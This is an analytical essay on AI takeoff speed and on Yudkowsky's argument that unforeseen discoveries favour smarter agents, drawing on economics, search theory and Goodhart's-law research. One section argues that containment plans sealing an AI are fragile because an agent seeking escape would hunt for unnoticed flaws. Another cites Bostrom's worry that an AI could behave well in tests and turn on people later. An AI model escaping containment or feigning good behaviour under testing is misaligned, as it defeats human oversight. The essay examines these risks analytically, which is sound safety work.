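The post asked why nobody had seen a program teach itself chess from nothing but the rules. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero did that, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. So a machine can find strong ideas without human hints, at least where it is quick and easy to tell good ideas from bad ones. AlphaZero could do this because every game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and it could play millions of games.

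AI research often lacks a cheap test of new ideas, because a small experiment can badly underrate an idea that would work well in a large training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much computing power various innovations save when training language models, and found that the savings from two of them depended on scale. The first was replacing the LSTM, an older neural network that reads text one piece at a time, with the transformer, which processes a whole passage in parallel and underlies today's language models. The second was a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data. An AI system would face the same difficulty unless it could work out from theory, or from a series of small runs, what would happen at full scale.

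### Power over the world and speed of improvement

Even a spectacular discovery need not make AI improve faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has separate sections on an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion. A new vaccine would be part of the technology explosion and do almost nothing for the intelligence explosion. Most of Yudkowsky's examples in his section on unknown unknowns, such as new physical laws, also concern what a superintelligence could do in the world.

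Greater power can speed up takeoff, but the effect usually takes longer to arrive. Earlier in his report, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that learns to predict protein structures. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machines, which eventually build much faster processors. Each step depends on chemistry and manufacturing, whereas a better learning algorithm can be used in the very next training run.

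Fermi's reactor in Chicago also shows why such delays matter. Its k, the number of new neutrons per neutron, was 1.0006. About 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, when fission products decayed, and without them k was 0.9946. The reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived, and it doubled every two minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. Similarly, an unforeseen discovery that helps only after two years of building factories could start growth in a process that would otherwise die out, without making that growth fast.

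In the toy model with fixed experiments, an insight that doubled the researchers' thinking speed would not shorten the three-month minimum. The fourth premise depends on discoveries that relieve the current bottleneck in research, and these are probably a small fraction of the useful discoveries a smarter agent might make.

### Discoveries already in the trend

Many forecasts of AI progress start from a trend, such as the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. These trends already include the effects of past unknown unknowns. In 2012 nobody could have named the transformer as a coming advance, but Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and a trend fitted to data from 2012 to 2023 includes its effect. Anyone who extends that trend already assumes that surprises will keep arriving at about the same rate. Predicting faster progress than the trend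 because surprises are likely would count them twice.

Surprises may account for much of the trend in algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the innovations it tested gave small savings. Together they produced less than a tenfold gain, or roughly 10% of the total improvement at 2023 levels of computing power. Much of the rest came from the transformer and the new rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data.

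Suppose that efficiency has been rising threefold a year, with foreseeable improvements contributing a factor of 1.25 and unforeseen ones a factor of 2.4. A forecaster who projects the threefold trend and then multiplies by another 2.4 for surprises gets 7.2. Over two years, the forecast becomes a 52-fold gain instead of a ninefold one. The higher figure is correct only if AI researchers produce twice as many unforeseen improvements a year as human researchers did, which would make the yearly gain 1.25 × 2.4 × 2.4, or 7.2. They might, but a claim that they are that much better at research needs its own evidence. The forecaster must also check that the model doesn't already include this advantage, for example by treating AI researchers as a larger or faster research staff.

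The double-counting problem doesn't apply to models that add up the effects of known mechanisms, as the toy model does. Such models leave out all unforeseen discoveries, including those that human researchers would have made anyway, so Yudkowsky's argument applies to them in full.

Past trends are also a poor guide to the rate of rare discoveries. If large surprises arrive at random at a steady average rate, and two occur in a decade, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 per decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that the measured rate of progress depends strongly on which older algorithm is used for comparison. A forecaster will therefore find it hard to estimate the historical rate of surprise, and so to tell whether AI researchers are beating it.

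Finally, a trend reflects only the surprises that moved the quantity on the graph. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), accepts that steady lines often continue for another year or two. It objects that people usually want to know what happens when the line reaches a certain height, which the line doesn't show. An unforeseen ability could appear while the measured quantity stays exactly on trend.

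### The empty sky

Yudkowsky allows one general limit on what a superintelligence might discover. Astronomers have found no sign of any other civilisation, although the universe is old and contains an enormous number of stars. This puzzle, the Fermi paradox, becomes much harder if faster-than-light travel is possible, because travellers could have come from very far away. The lack of any sign is therefore some evidence that nobody will ever discover such travel, except perhaps a kind that needs a receiver to be sent ahead slower than light. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to time travel, since the present isn't full of visitors from the future, and to any other unknown technology that many civilisations would have used visibly.

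The strength of this evidence depends on how many civilisations exist. One reader of the LessWrong post gave an example with a 70% chance that intelligent life is rare, a 20% chance that it is common and visible, a 5% chance that it is common but hidden, and a 5% chance that it is common but destroys itself. An empty sky rules out the visible case and raises the chance that intelligent life is rare to 87.5%. In this example, the sky is probably empty because there are few or no other civilisations to see.

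A similar calculation works for a technology. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that some highly visible technology is possible, and thinks that any civilisation close enough to be seen would have used it. If there is a 30% chance that such a civilisation exists, seeing no sign of the technology lowers the 10% only to about 7%. Faster-than-light travel would bring far more civilisations within reach. If that raised the 30% to 95%, the chance that faster-than-light travel is possible would fall from 10% to about 0.6%. *Strong uncontainability*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, calls the Fermi paradox "weak evidence" about the limits of powerful agents, which seems right for most technologies but too cautious for faster-than-light travel.

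The empty sky is evidence against the more exotic physics in Yudkowsky's section, but it is hardly evidence against the discoveries most likely to speed up AI research. A training method that needs a hundredth of the usual computing power, for example, would leave no trace that a telescope could detect. The empty sky also doesn't help much to distinguish fast takeoffs from slow ones, because a civilisation that began spreading a million years ago would look much the same today whether its takeoff had lasted a week or a century.

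### What could count against the argument

A defender can answer any limit a sceptic proposes by saying that a superintelligence might find a way around it that nobody has thought of. The 2011 LessWrong post complained about this reply. It predicted that if an AI couldn't use nanotechnology, believers would suggest something still unimagined, and asked, "But what, magic?"

Sceptical theists make a similar argument in the philosophy of religion. They defend belief in God against the problem of evil by saying that God may allow suffering for reasons that humans cannot grasp. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the philosopher John Danaher argued that Bostrom reasoned similarly when he warned that an AI might behave well in every test and turn on people later, so good behaviour in tests proves little. Danaher thought that this reasoning gave mere possibilities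 far too much weight and, taken seriously, would cast suspicion on every AI system already in use. But he also took seriously the idea that Bostrom may have been too optimistic, if the possibilities that humans can imagine are only a small fraction of those that exist.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises as unfalsifiable Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that AI systems trained by current methods will end up with alien goals. The criticism was not aimed at the argument about unknown unknowns, but it is reasonable to apply the same test there. A theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences, and none about the systems that come before them, can't be checked until it is too late to matter.

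Yudkowsky had seen the problem in 2013. He wrote that an argument nobody can defeat is "insensitive to reality", and made three concessions:

- He didn't know of any procedure by which people in a world without significant returns on unknown unknowns could discover that they lived in one.
- The argument doesn't justify certainty. Nobody should give a probability of one to a being slightly smarter than a human taking over the universe in five seconds, and Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know what probability to give to less extreme feats.
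- He meant his main case for fast takeoff to stand without the argument, and put the section last for that reason. In a footnote he predicted, wearily, that critics would ignore this.

The last concession is a fair defence as long as the main case supports fast takeoff on its own. That case rests on evidence that could turn out either way, such as whether each further gain in human intelligence took more selection than the last. If the evidence came to favour steeply diminishing returns, and a defender of fast takeoff then appealed to unknown discoveries instead, the charge of unfalsifiability would be justified.

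Yudkowsky is too pessimistic about the lack of a procedure. The conclusion of his argument is that models will tend to underestimate a smarter agent, and a record of forecasts can count for or against that, even though no finite search can refute the claim that a useful unknown possibility exists somewhere. Suppose one forecaster accepts the argument and expects progress to be faster than forecast in 70% of the misses caused by unmodelled factors, while another expects 50%. If progress is faster than forecast in ten of the next 20 such misses, the evidence favours the second forecaster by nearly 6 to 1. If it is faster in 14, the evidence favours the first by about 5 to 1.

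Such a test would be messy, because people would have to write down the models in advance and agree afterwards on which misses came from something outside them. Misses with today's systems would also be only weak evidence about agents far smarter than people. A more direct test would look at where the gains come from once AI systems do most AI research. Suppose those systems worked for years with plenty of computing power, and gains came at about the forecast rate, almost all from methods that forecasters had already listed. Returns on unknown unknowns would then look small. The harder the systems had searched for new methods, the stronger this evidence would be.

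### Policies that need an upper bound

The argument changed little for Yudkowsky. He took it to mean that takeoff might be faster than he expected, that limits on a smarter agent's abilities are unreliable, and that people would probably get only one chance to build such an agent safely. He already believed all three, and had chosen policies meant to work even if a superintelligence could think of something he hadn't.

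It matters much more to someone whose policy works only if a smarter agent can't do a particular thing. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* notes that people may be unable to put a low upper limit on the success of an agent that knows rules they don't. A cap on the computing power used in training, for example, keeps AI below a given capability only if nobody finds a much more efficient way to train it. Another such policy is to seal an AI inside a computer with very limited outputs. *Strong uncontainability* asks whether anyone could reasonably be closer to 20% or 80% confident that such a seal had worked, even under the best conditions.

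An upper bound is easier to get wrong than an estimate of average speed because a single exception makes it false. Suppose a containment plan blocks 100 routes of escape, and each block has an independent 1% chance of having a flaw nobody has thought of. The chance of at least one flaw is then 63%. Random events might never expose the flaw, but an agent that wanted to escape would look for it. By contrast, a 1% chance of one unlisted shortcut would barely change the expected length of a takeoff. This is a good reason to think Yudkowsky's argument is more relevant to containment than to timing.

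Barnett and colleagues would make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and correcting the problems that appear. They point out that language models became much more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But the method also relies on a bound, though a looser one, because no version can be so far ahead of the last that its first serious failure can't be corrected. They expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages, as most technologies do. If they are right, unforeseen gains that arrive in small steps do little harm to their plan, and only a large jump between two versions would defeat it.

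Yudkowsky does accept some limits on superintelligence. In the discussion under MIRI's announcement of his report, he appears to have written that he never expected superintelligences to solve NP-hard problems, a class of problems for which no known method is fast in every case. Readers had worried that predicting how proteins fold might be one of them, which would have undermined his nanotechnology scenario. The reply was that cells fold proteins all the time, so the cases that matter in practice can't be that hard. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It didn't need a general solution to NP-hard problems, because the mathematical limit concerns the worst cases and biologists needed only ordinary ones.

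## How much an agent gains by searching options nobody has modelled

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that a smarter agent can find helpful possibilities and tell them from harmful ones. Even if it can, it will gain little from searching a thousand options if the best is barely better than the rest.

### The best of many draws

A simple model treats the value of each unmodelled option as a random number. The agent examines n options, learns exactly what each is worth and uses the best one. It loses nothing by examining bad options, so it benefits from a wide spread of values even when the average option is worthless.

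How fast the gain grows with n depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very good options become rare. In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, they become rare very quickly. In an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, each extra unit of value makes options about 2.7 times as rare. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 has a much fatter tail, because doubling the value makes options only four times as rare. The expected value of the best option is:

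| Distribution of values | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Pareto (exponent 2, minimum 1) | 5.7 | 17.7 | 56 |

The expected best of n options is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n for the exponential distribution and close to √(πn) for this Pareto distribution. The units are arbitrary, so the useful comparison is along each row. Going from 100 options to 1,000 raises the expected best by 29% in the normal case and 44% in the exponential case, but more than triples it in the Pareto case.

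New records become rarer at the same rate whether the options' values follow a normal, exponential or Pareto distribution. After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves a version of this for essentially any continuous distribution. The distribution's tail determines how large each record is. If the best option so far is at the level expected after 1,000 draws, the next record will beat it by about 0.27 on average in the normal case and by 1 in the exponential case. In the Pareto case, the next record will be twice the current best on average.

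Past discoveries are a poor guide to the value of rare, highly valuable options. Two forecasters might agree that the typical option is worth about 1.5 and that one in 100 is worth more than 10. If one assumes an exponential tail and the other a Pareto tail, the first would expect one option in a million to be worth more than 30, and the second would expect it to be worth more than 1,000. A few hundred past discoveries would probably include none worth more than 30, so they would give no direct evidence about the range where the forecasters disagree most.

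A few industries have enough data to estimate a tail. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) used about 1,505 experiments in which Microsoft tested changes to its search engine, Bing, and estimated a tail exponent between 1 and 2, which means a tail even fatter than the Pareto in the table. AI research may be similar, since two innovations account for much of the measured progress in training language models. But two successes are far too few to measure a tail, and nobody has observed the tail for methods that only a superhuman researcher would try.

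A smarter agent might also examine better ideas instead of more of them. In the normal case, an agent whose average idea is 0.73 standard deviations better gets as much from 100 ideas as its rival gets from 1,000. In the Pareto case, its ideas would have to be more than three times as valuable as its rival's to make up for the same tenfold difference. Good judgement about where to look can therefore replace a lot of searching if the tail is thin, but much less if it is fat.

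### Tail shape and economic growth

Economists have used the same model to explain long-run growth. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, wanted to know why productivity growth and patenting in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In Kortum's model, researchers draw new production techniques at random and the economy uses the best, so breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances. If the tail is Pareto with exponent β, then in the long run

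growth rate of productivity = growth rate of the number of draws ÷ β.

If the number of techniques tested grows by 10% a year and β is 2, productivity grows by 5% a year. With an exponential tail, the same growth in testing would add only a constant amount to productivity each year, so productivity's percentage growth rate would shrink towards zero.

The number of possible techniques can grow much faster than the number of researchers, because new ideas are often combinations of old ones. Twenty ingredients allow about a million combinations, and 40 allow about a trillion. Jones reports the economist George Akerlof's remark that most of these combinations are probably like chicken ice cream. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by the supply of potential ideas than by people's ability to turn them into something usable.

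Jones combined the two models by assuming that researchers test every combination of N ingredients and that N grows at a steady percentage rate. The number of draws then grows so fast that even thin tails can produce steady productivity growth. Productivity grows at the same rate as N if the tail is exponential, and at half that rate if it is normal. But Jones found that growth isn't steady for some other tails. If the logarithm of an idea's value follows a normal distribution, the growth rate keeps rising. With the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans and which has a thinner tail than the normal distribution, productivity rises only by a constant amount per year.

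The same growth in searching can therefore produce linear, exponential or explosive progress. Many takeoff models contain a parameter for the returns to research, and choosing its value amounts to guessing about the tail, including the part that no researcher has reached.

Patent counts offer some indirect evidence about how thick the tails are. In Kortum's model, each record is a large proportional improvement, so a constant flow of new patents is enough for steady growth. With thin tails, the records are small and the economy needs ever more of them. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model. But by 2019 the US patent office was granting 390,000 a year, including those to foreign inventors, and Jones cites a measure of breakthrough patents that rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Jones takes this as support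 for combinations with thin tails, but acknowledges that the meaning of a patent has changed and that there is no solid measure of innovation. The Bing data suggest fat tails instead. Tails may differ between fields, in which case an economy-wide estimate would be of little use for AI research.

Jones's model also requires researchers to evaluate an enormous number of combinations. The defence is that they can reject most of them at a glance, as chess grandmasters do with bad lines of play. This works when researchers already know what a bad option looks like, but it is less convincing for options nobody has modelled, because a useful new method may look bad until someone tries it.

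### When to stop looking

So far the agent has searched for free. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best strategy for a searcher who has to pay. Pandora faces a row of closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and a price for opening it, and keeps only the best reward she finds. She can give every box a reservation price, z, by considering that box alone. If boxes open without delay, z is the number that satisfies

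cost of opening the box = E[max(reward − z, 0)],

where E means the expected value. Pandora should always open the box with the highest reservation price, and stop when the best reward in hand exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

In Weitzman's example, an organisation can develop two cheaper ways of making a product. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha is worth 55.5 on its own and omega only 19.7. Yet the organisation should try omega first and develop alpha if omega fails, because that plan is worth 56.3, while starting with alpha is worth 55.9.

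A box's reservation price, z, depends only on the upper end of its reward distribution, so changing the probabilities of rewards below z makes no difference. Spreading out the rewards above z makes the box more attractive. This gives a formal basis to Yudkowsky's claim that an agent can select the good part of the variance. The argument holds only if Pandora can see what is in an open box and leave it there.

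The rule also shows how much cheaper testing is worth. Suppose Pandora has an unlimited supply of identical boxes and there is no delay. Using the three distributions from before, her results are:

| Distribution of rewards | Average number opened at 0.01 each | Net gain at 0.01 each | Net gain at 0.001 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 38 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Exponential | 100 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Pareto | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

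If AI cut the resources needed for each test to a tenth, the net gain from searching would rise by about 40% in the normal case, 50% in the exponential case and 900% in the Pareto case. But AI may reduce the resources needed to think of ideas much more than those needed to test them. A full training run to test an idea would use the same chips for the same time, however quickly an AI system had thought of the idea.

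An agent can test more options by making each test smaller. Azevedo and colleagues show that this works better than running a few large tests when the tail is fat enough, because a rough test is enough to spot a huge success. When the tail is thinner, a few large tests work better. However, their model assumes that small tests are noisy but unbiased, whereas in AI, some ideas systematically look worse in small training runs than they really are.

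Weitzman listed other features of real research that the model leaves out. In the model, for example, Pandora opens one box at a time and learns nothing about the others from what she finds. AI researchers can run many experiments in parallel and use the results to choose later ones, so the model probably understates how well a capable agent could search.

### The optimizer's curse

Pandora learns exactly what each box contains, but an AI system choosing among research ideas would usually have only estimates. The idea with the highest estimate tends to rank first partly because its value was overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth zero. If the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation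 of 1, the highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 too high on average.

The disappointment is smaller when one option really is better than the others, but it shrinks slowly as the gap widens. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that a simulation error had led them to understate it. When the true values are one unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first published.

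In a search through unlisted options, both the true values and the errors in estimating them would vary. Suppose each follows a standard normal distribution, independently of the other. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 100 estimates is expected to be 2.51 × √2, or about 3.5. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from the true values, so the option with the highest estimate is worth, on average, half its estimate, or about 1.8.

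Searching more options still helps, but the real gain is half the estimated one. With 1,000 options, the highest estimate is about 4.6 and the option behind it is worth about 2.3. An agent that trusted its estimates could still make itself worse off. If it already had a method known to be worth 2, it would abandon that method for the best-looking of the 100 options and lose 0.2 on average. An agent that knew how noisy its estimates were would halve them first and usually keep the old method. Forecasters should make a similar reduction when an AI system or a company estimates the gains from the ideas it has chosen to pursue.

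Judging options accurately can help an agent far more than examining more of them. If the errors were three times as large, the best-looking of 100 options would be worth only 0.8 on average. To get back to 1.8, the agent would have to examine roughly 50 million options.

### When more search makes the choice worse

Normally distributed errors are a favourable case, because very large ones almost never happen. Suppose that 99% of tests are perfectly accurate and 1% are broken and always read 20, while true values still follow a standard normal distribution. An agent that examines 10 options and picks the highest reading will probably meet no broken test, and its choice is worth about 1.4 on average. With 100 options, the chance of meeting at least one broken test is 63%, and the average falls to 0.9. With 1,000 options, the agent almost certainly picks an option whose test is broken, and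 such options are worth zero on average.

Research on Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, has made this contrast precise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that selecting for ever-higher estimates raises the expected true value without limit if true values have no upper bound and the errors are independent of them and have a thin enough tail. With fat-tailed errors, the result can reverse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the measure can even become negatively correlated with the goal.

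Errors can also be linked to true values. For bell curves, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that an option selected for a very high estimate has an expected true value of about

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × the estimate,

where a is the variance of the true values, b is the variance of the errors and c is the covariance between them. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the one half from the earlier example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true values vary more than errors do, which guarantees a positive answer. Without that assumption, the answer can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, so that bad ideas tend to get flattering estimates, the fraction is −1/4, and an option with an estimate of 4 is worth −1 on average. An AI system might face something like this if it searched for ideas that scored well on a benchmark, because some of the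 highest scores would come from methods that exploit flaws in the benchmark.

More accurate data do not always help, because the agent's model can contain a structural error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example with no noise. The true outcome is best at an intermediate treatment level and zero at the maximum, but the fitted model recommends the maximum. If the best level is 90% of the maximum, the model predicts that the maximum will achieve 95% of the best possible outcome. Searching for the highest prediction tends to select options whose outcomes the model most overestimates.

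In the example with broken tests, a clever agent could learn to ignore every reading of 20, because a true value that high is practically impossible under a bell curve. But if the true values have a fat tail, ignoring those readings is a mistake, because one might be a real breakthrough. In simulations, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) found that a standard correction, which pulls all estimates towards the average, can do worse than no correction when true effects have very fat tails. The paper's more flexible correction did better than no correction throughout. To judge an extraordinary result, the agent needs some idea of how fat the tails are for both the true values and the test errors, and its forecasters have little evidence about either.

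### Harm that shows only after use

Some options pass every test but do damage later. A new training method might improve an AI system's scores while introducing a fault that corrupts the next year of research. If the tests cannot detect the fault, choosing the option with the best results does not help avoid it.

Suppose the agent replaces a known method worth 1 with the best-looking of 100 unmodelled options, worth about 1.8 before any hidden harm. A 4% chance of a hidden harm that would reduce the value by 20 is enough to cancel the gain of 0.8. The agent might still do well by trying the new option on a small scale first, if the harm would appear at that scale and could be reversed.

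Weitzman notes in a footnote that the model also covers searches in which opening a box may cause a catastrophic accident that destroys all the rewards and ends the search. Suppose each box costs 0.01 to open and carries a 1% chance of such an accident. Pandora's net gain then falls from 1.9 to about 1.6 in the normal case, from 4.6 to 3.2 in the exponential case, and from 100 to about 9.5 in the Pareto case. The huge gains from a fat tail usually come only after thousands of attempts, and an agent that takes a 1% risk each time has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts. Fat tails are the strongest reason to expect large gains from unlisted options, but a small risk of disaster also reduces those gains the most.

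### Actions the agent has to discover

All of these models give the agent a supply of options to examine, but an agent facing unknown unknowns must first discover that an option exists. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies this problem using Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard model in which an agent moves between states and receives rewards that depend on its actions. The paper adds an action called "explore", which sometimes reveals an action the agent did not know about.

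Whether the agent can learn to act almost as well as possible depends on how quickly its chance of discovering a new action falls as attempts fail. Let D(t) be the chance that the tth attempt reveals a new action, given that one remains and all earlier attempts have failed. If D(t) is always below 1 and the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … is finite, no learning method can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. If the sum is infinite, Halpern and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves it with any desired probability below 1.

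In their main example, D(t) is 1/(t + 1)², so the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The probability of still having found nothing after t attempts is

(t + 2) / (2(t + 1)),

which never falls to one half. An agent has a 45% chance of success after ten attempts and just under 50% after ten million. The agent in this example knows that exactly one better action exists and how much it would pay, but this doesn't help it find the action. Halpern and colleagues compare it to a mathematician who knows how valuable a certain proof would be but has no idea what the proof is.

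If D(t), the chance of having found nothing after t attempts, is 1/(t + 1) instead, the agent has a 99% chance of success after 99 attempts. Some searches fall between these cases and succeed eventually, but far too late. If D(t) falls as 1/ln t, for example, the agent needs about 22,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success and about 10⁴³ for 99%.

This result matters for AI systems whose main advantage is speed, because faster thinking allows more attempts, and in the main example a millionfold increase in attempts adds less than five percentage points. A more intelligent agent might do better by changing D(t), for example by working out which kinds of method are worth exploring. Halpern and colleagues note that a sophisticated mathematician understands the space of possible proofs better than a beginner does. But their theorem takes D(t) as given, and nobody knows what D(t) is for AI research.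 The theorem also concerns a guarantee of near-optimal behaviour, which is a demanding standard. A 45% chance of finding a better action is still a gain, provided that exploring is safe and takes few resources.

### When the lean is positive

Searching more options cannot lower an agent's expected results, apart from the time and resources spent searching, if the agent can always return to its known method, discounts its estimates correctly, and can see any harm before it commits. This holds for every tail shape. Under these conditions, a model that omits some options will either underestimate the agent's expected results or get them right, so Yudkowsky is right about the direction of the error.

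An agent searching near the limits of its understanding may not meet these conditions. It would have little experience of how its tests fail there, and some kinds of harm might be as new to it as the benefits. This weakens the case most for strange discoveries in areas where nobody can easily run a trial. The case is stronger for discoveries such as a faster method for a standard calculation, because the agent can check the answer and measure the time saved before using the method.

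The gain also depends on how much the options differ from one another. Suppose the values of 100 options follow standard normal distributions, but 90% of the variance comes from a factor they all share, such as an obstacle that every option faces. Choosing a different option doesn't change the shared factor, so the agent can select only on the remaining 10%. Even with perfect estimates, the expected value of the best option is about 0.8, compared with 2.51 if the options were independent.

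## Unknown obstacles that slow self-improvement

Most surprises in large projects are obstacles that an agent must deal with to reach its goal, unlike a harmful method it discovers, which it can choose not to use.

### Plans and trends

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. People planning a task tend to imagine it going as intended, so they underestimate how long it will take, even when they know similar tasks ran late. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, psychology students expected to finish their theses in 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Even their average estimate of how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible was only 48.6 days.

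Hofstadter's law, from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), is that things take longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. His example was computer chess. Early researchers thought a computer world champion was ten years away, and ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. But Hofstadter also guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion without it, so the obstacle he expected did not exist.

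In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of the more than 16,000 large projects in Flyvbjerg's database met both their budget and their schedule. The average cost overrun was 120% for nuclear power stations and 73% for IT projects, but only 1% for solar farms. Surprises don't account for all of these overruns, since Flyvbjerg argues that promoters often understate costs deliberately to win approval.

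Solar power surprised forecasters in the other direction, by getting cheaper faster than they projected. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. Costs fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade.

Progress in computer chips also outlasted many predictions of its end. Thorstad puts the number of transistors in the best circuits at 3,500 in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is 25 doublings in 50 years. Chipmakers met many obstacles in that time, and the industry's research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Companies made up for the fall by spending far more on research, so the obstacles made progress more expensive without showing in the transistor trend.

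The effect of unpredictable delays depends on whether a job needs every task to succeed or only one. Suppose ten tasks run at the same time, and each is independently as likely to take 6 months as 18. A project that needs all ten will take 18 months in all but one case in 1,024. If the tasks are instead ten attempts at the same invention and one success is enough, the search will take 6 months in all but one case in 1,024. A forecaster who uses the average of 12 months will nearly always be too optimistic about the project and too pessimistic about the search. Building a nuclear power station resembles the project. The solar industry's development was more like the search, because many manufacturers tried many processes and copied the ones that worked.

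A forecast based on a plan leaves out the steps nobody has thought of, and those steps usually add time. A forecast that extrapolates a trend already reflects past delays as well as past discoveries, so Hofstadter's law is no reason to lengthen it.

A large training run needs chips, electricity, data and working software all at once, while a search for a better algorithm needs only one success. Unforeseen factors therefore seem more likely to delay data centres than to delay the discovery of new methods.

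Even surprises that are equally likely to help or hinder can lengthen the average takeoff. Suppose a takeoff is forecast to last 12 months but is equally likely to go twice as fast or half as fast. It will then last either 6 months or 24, for an average of 15, yet its average speed will be 25% higher than forecast. Whether surprises make takeoff faster on average can therefore depend on whether one averages speed or duration.

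### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and gives reasons to expect slower growth even without bad planning. Thorstad considers the growth the hypothesis requires extraordinary, and so thinks its defenders need unusually strong evidence.

One objection to rapid self-improvement is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Thorstad accepts that AI systems could handle large stocks of knowledge better than people can. But replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking.

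Research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014 while chip capacity doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. If the same were true of each generation in the toy model, where researchers double in speed every time, the first four generations would take 25 months instead of 22.5. The acceleration would stop only if the research needed doubled with each generation. Thorstad is right that small declines compound over many cycles, but in this example the researchers' speed grows faster than the amount of research needed.

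Thorstad also objects to the assumption that speed doubles. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence grows in the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in computing power.

This evidence depends heavily on the scale used to measure progress. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a 400-point lead means the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's. If a player gains 400 points every decade, the player's Elo rating grows linearly, but the ratio of the player's expected score to a fixed opponent's grows tenfold each decade. Neither the rating nor the ratio measures how much faster such a player would do AI research, which a takeoff forecast needs.

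Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Some bottlenecks are physical. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, pushing more energy through them risks overheating, and new factories cost billions of dollars. A takeoff model can include these because people already know about them. But people often discover a bottleneck only when other steps speed up, because nobody notices a slow step while the steps around it are slower.

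### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models. If a laboratory gained a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power.

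The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. They can do so fairly well if it is above 1, but each is of little use without the other if it is below 1. Suppose they start out equally important and labour rises a millionfold while computing power stays fixed. Research effort grows about 250,000-fold if the elasticity is 2, but only doubles if it is one half, and no amount of extra labour can raise it further. With an elasticity below 1, explosive growth would require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that a fixed human staff could produce the explosion unaided. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

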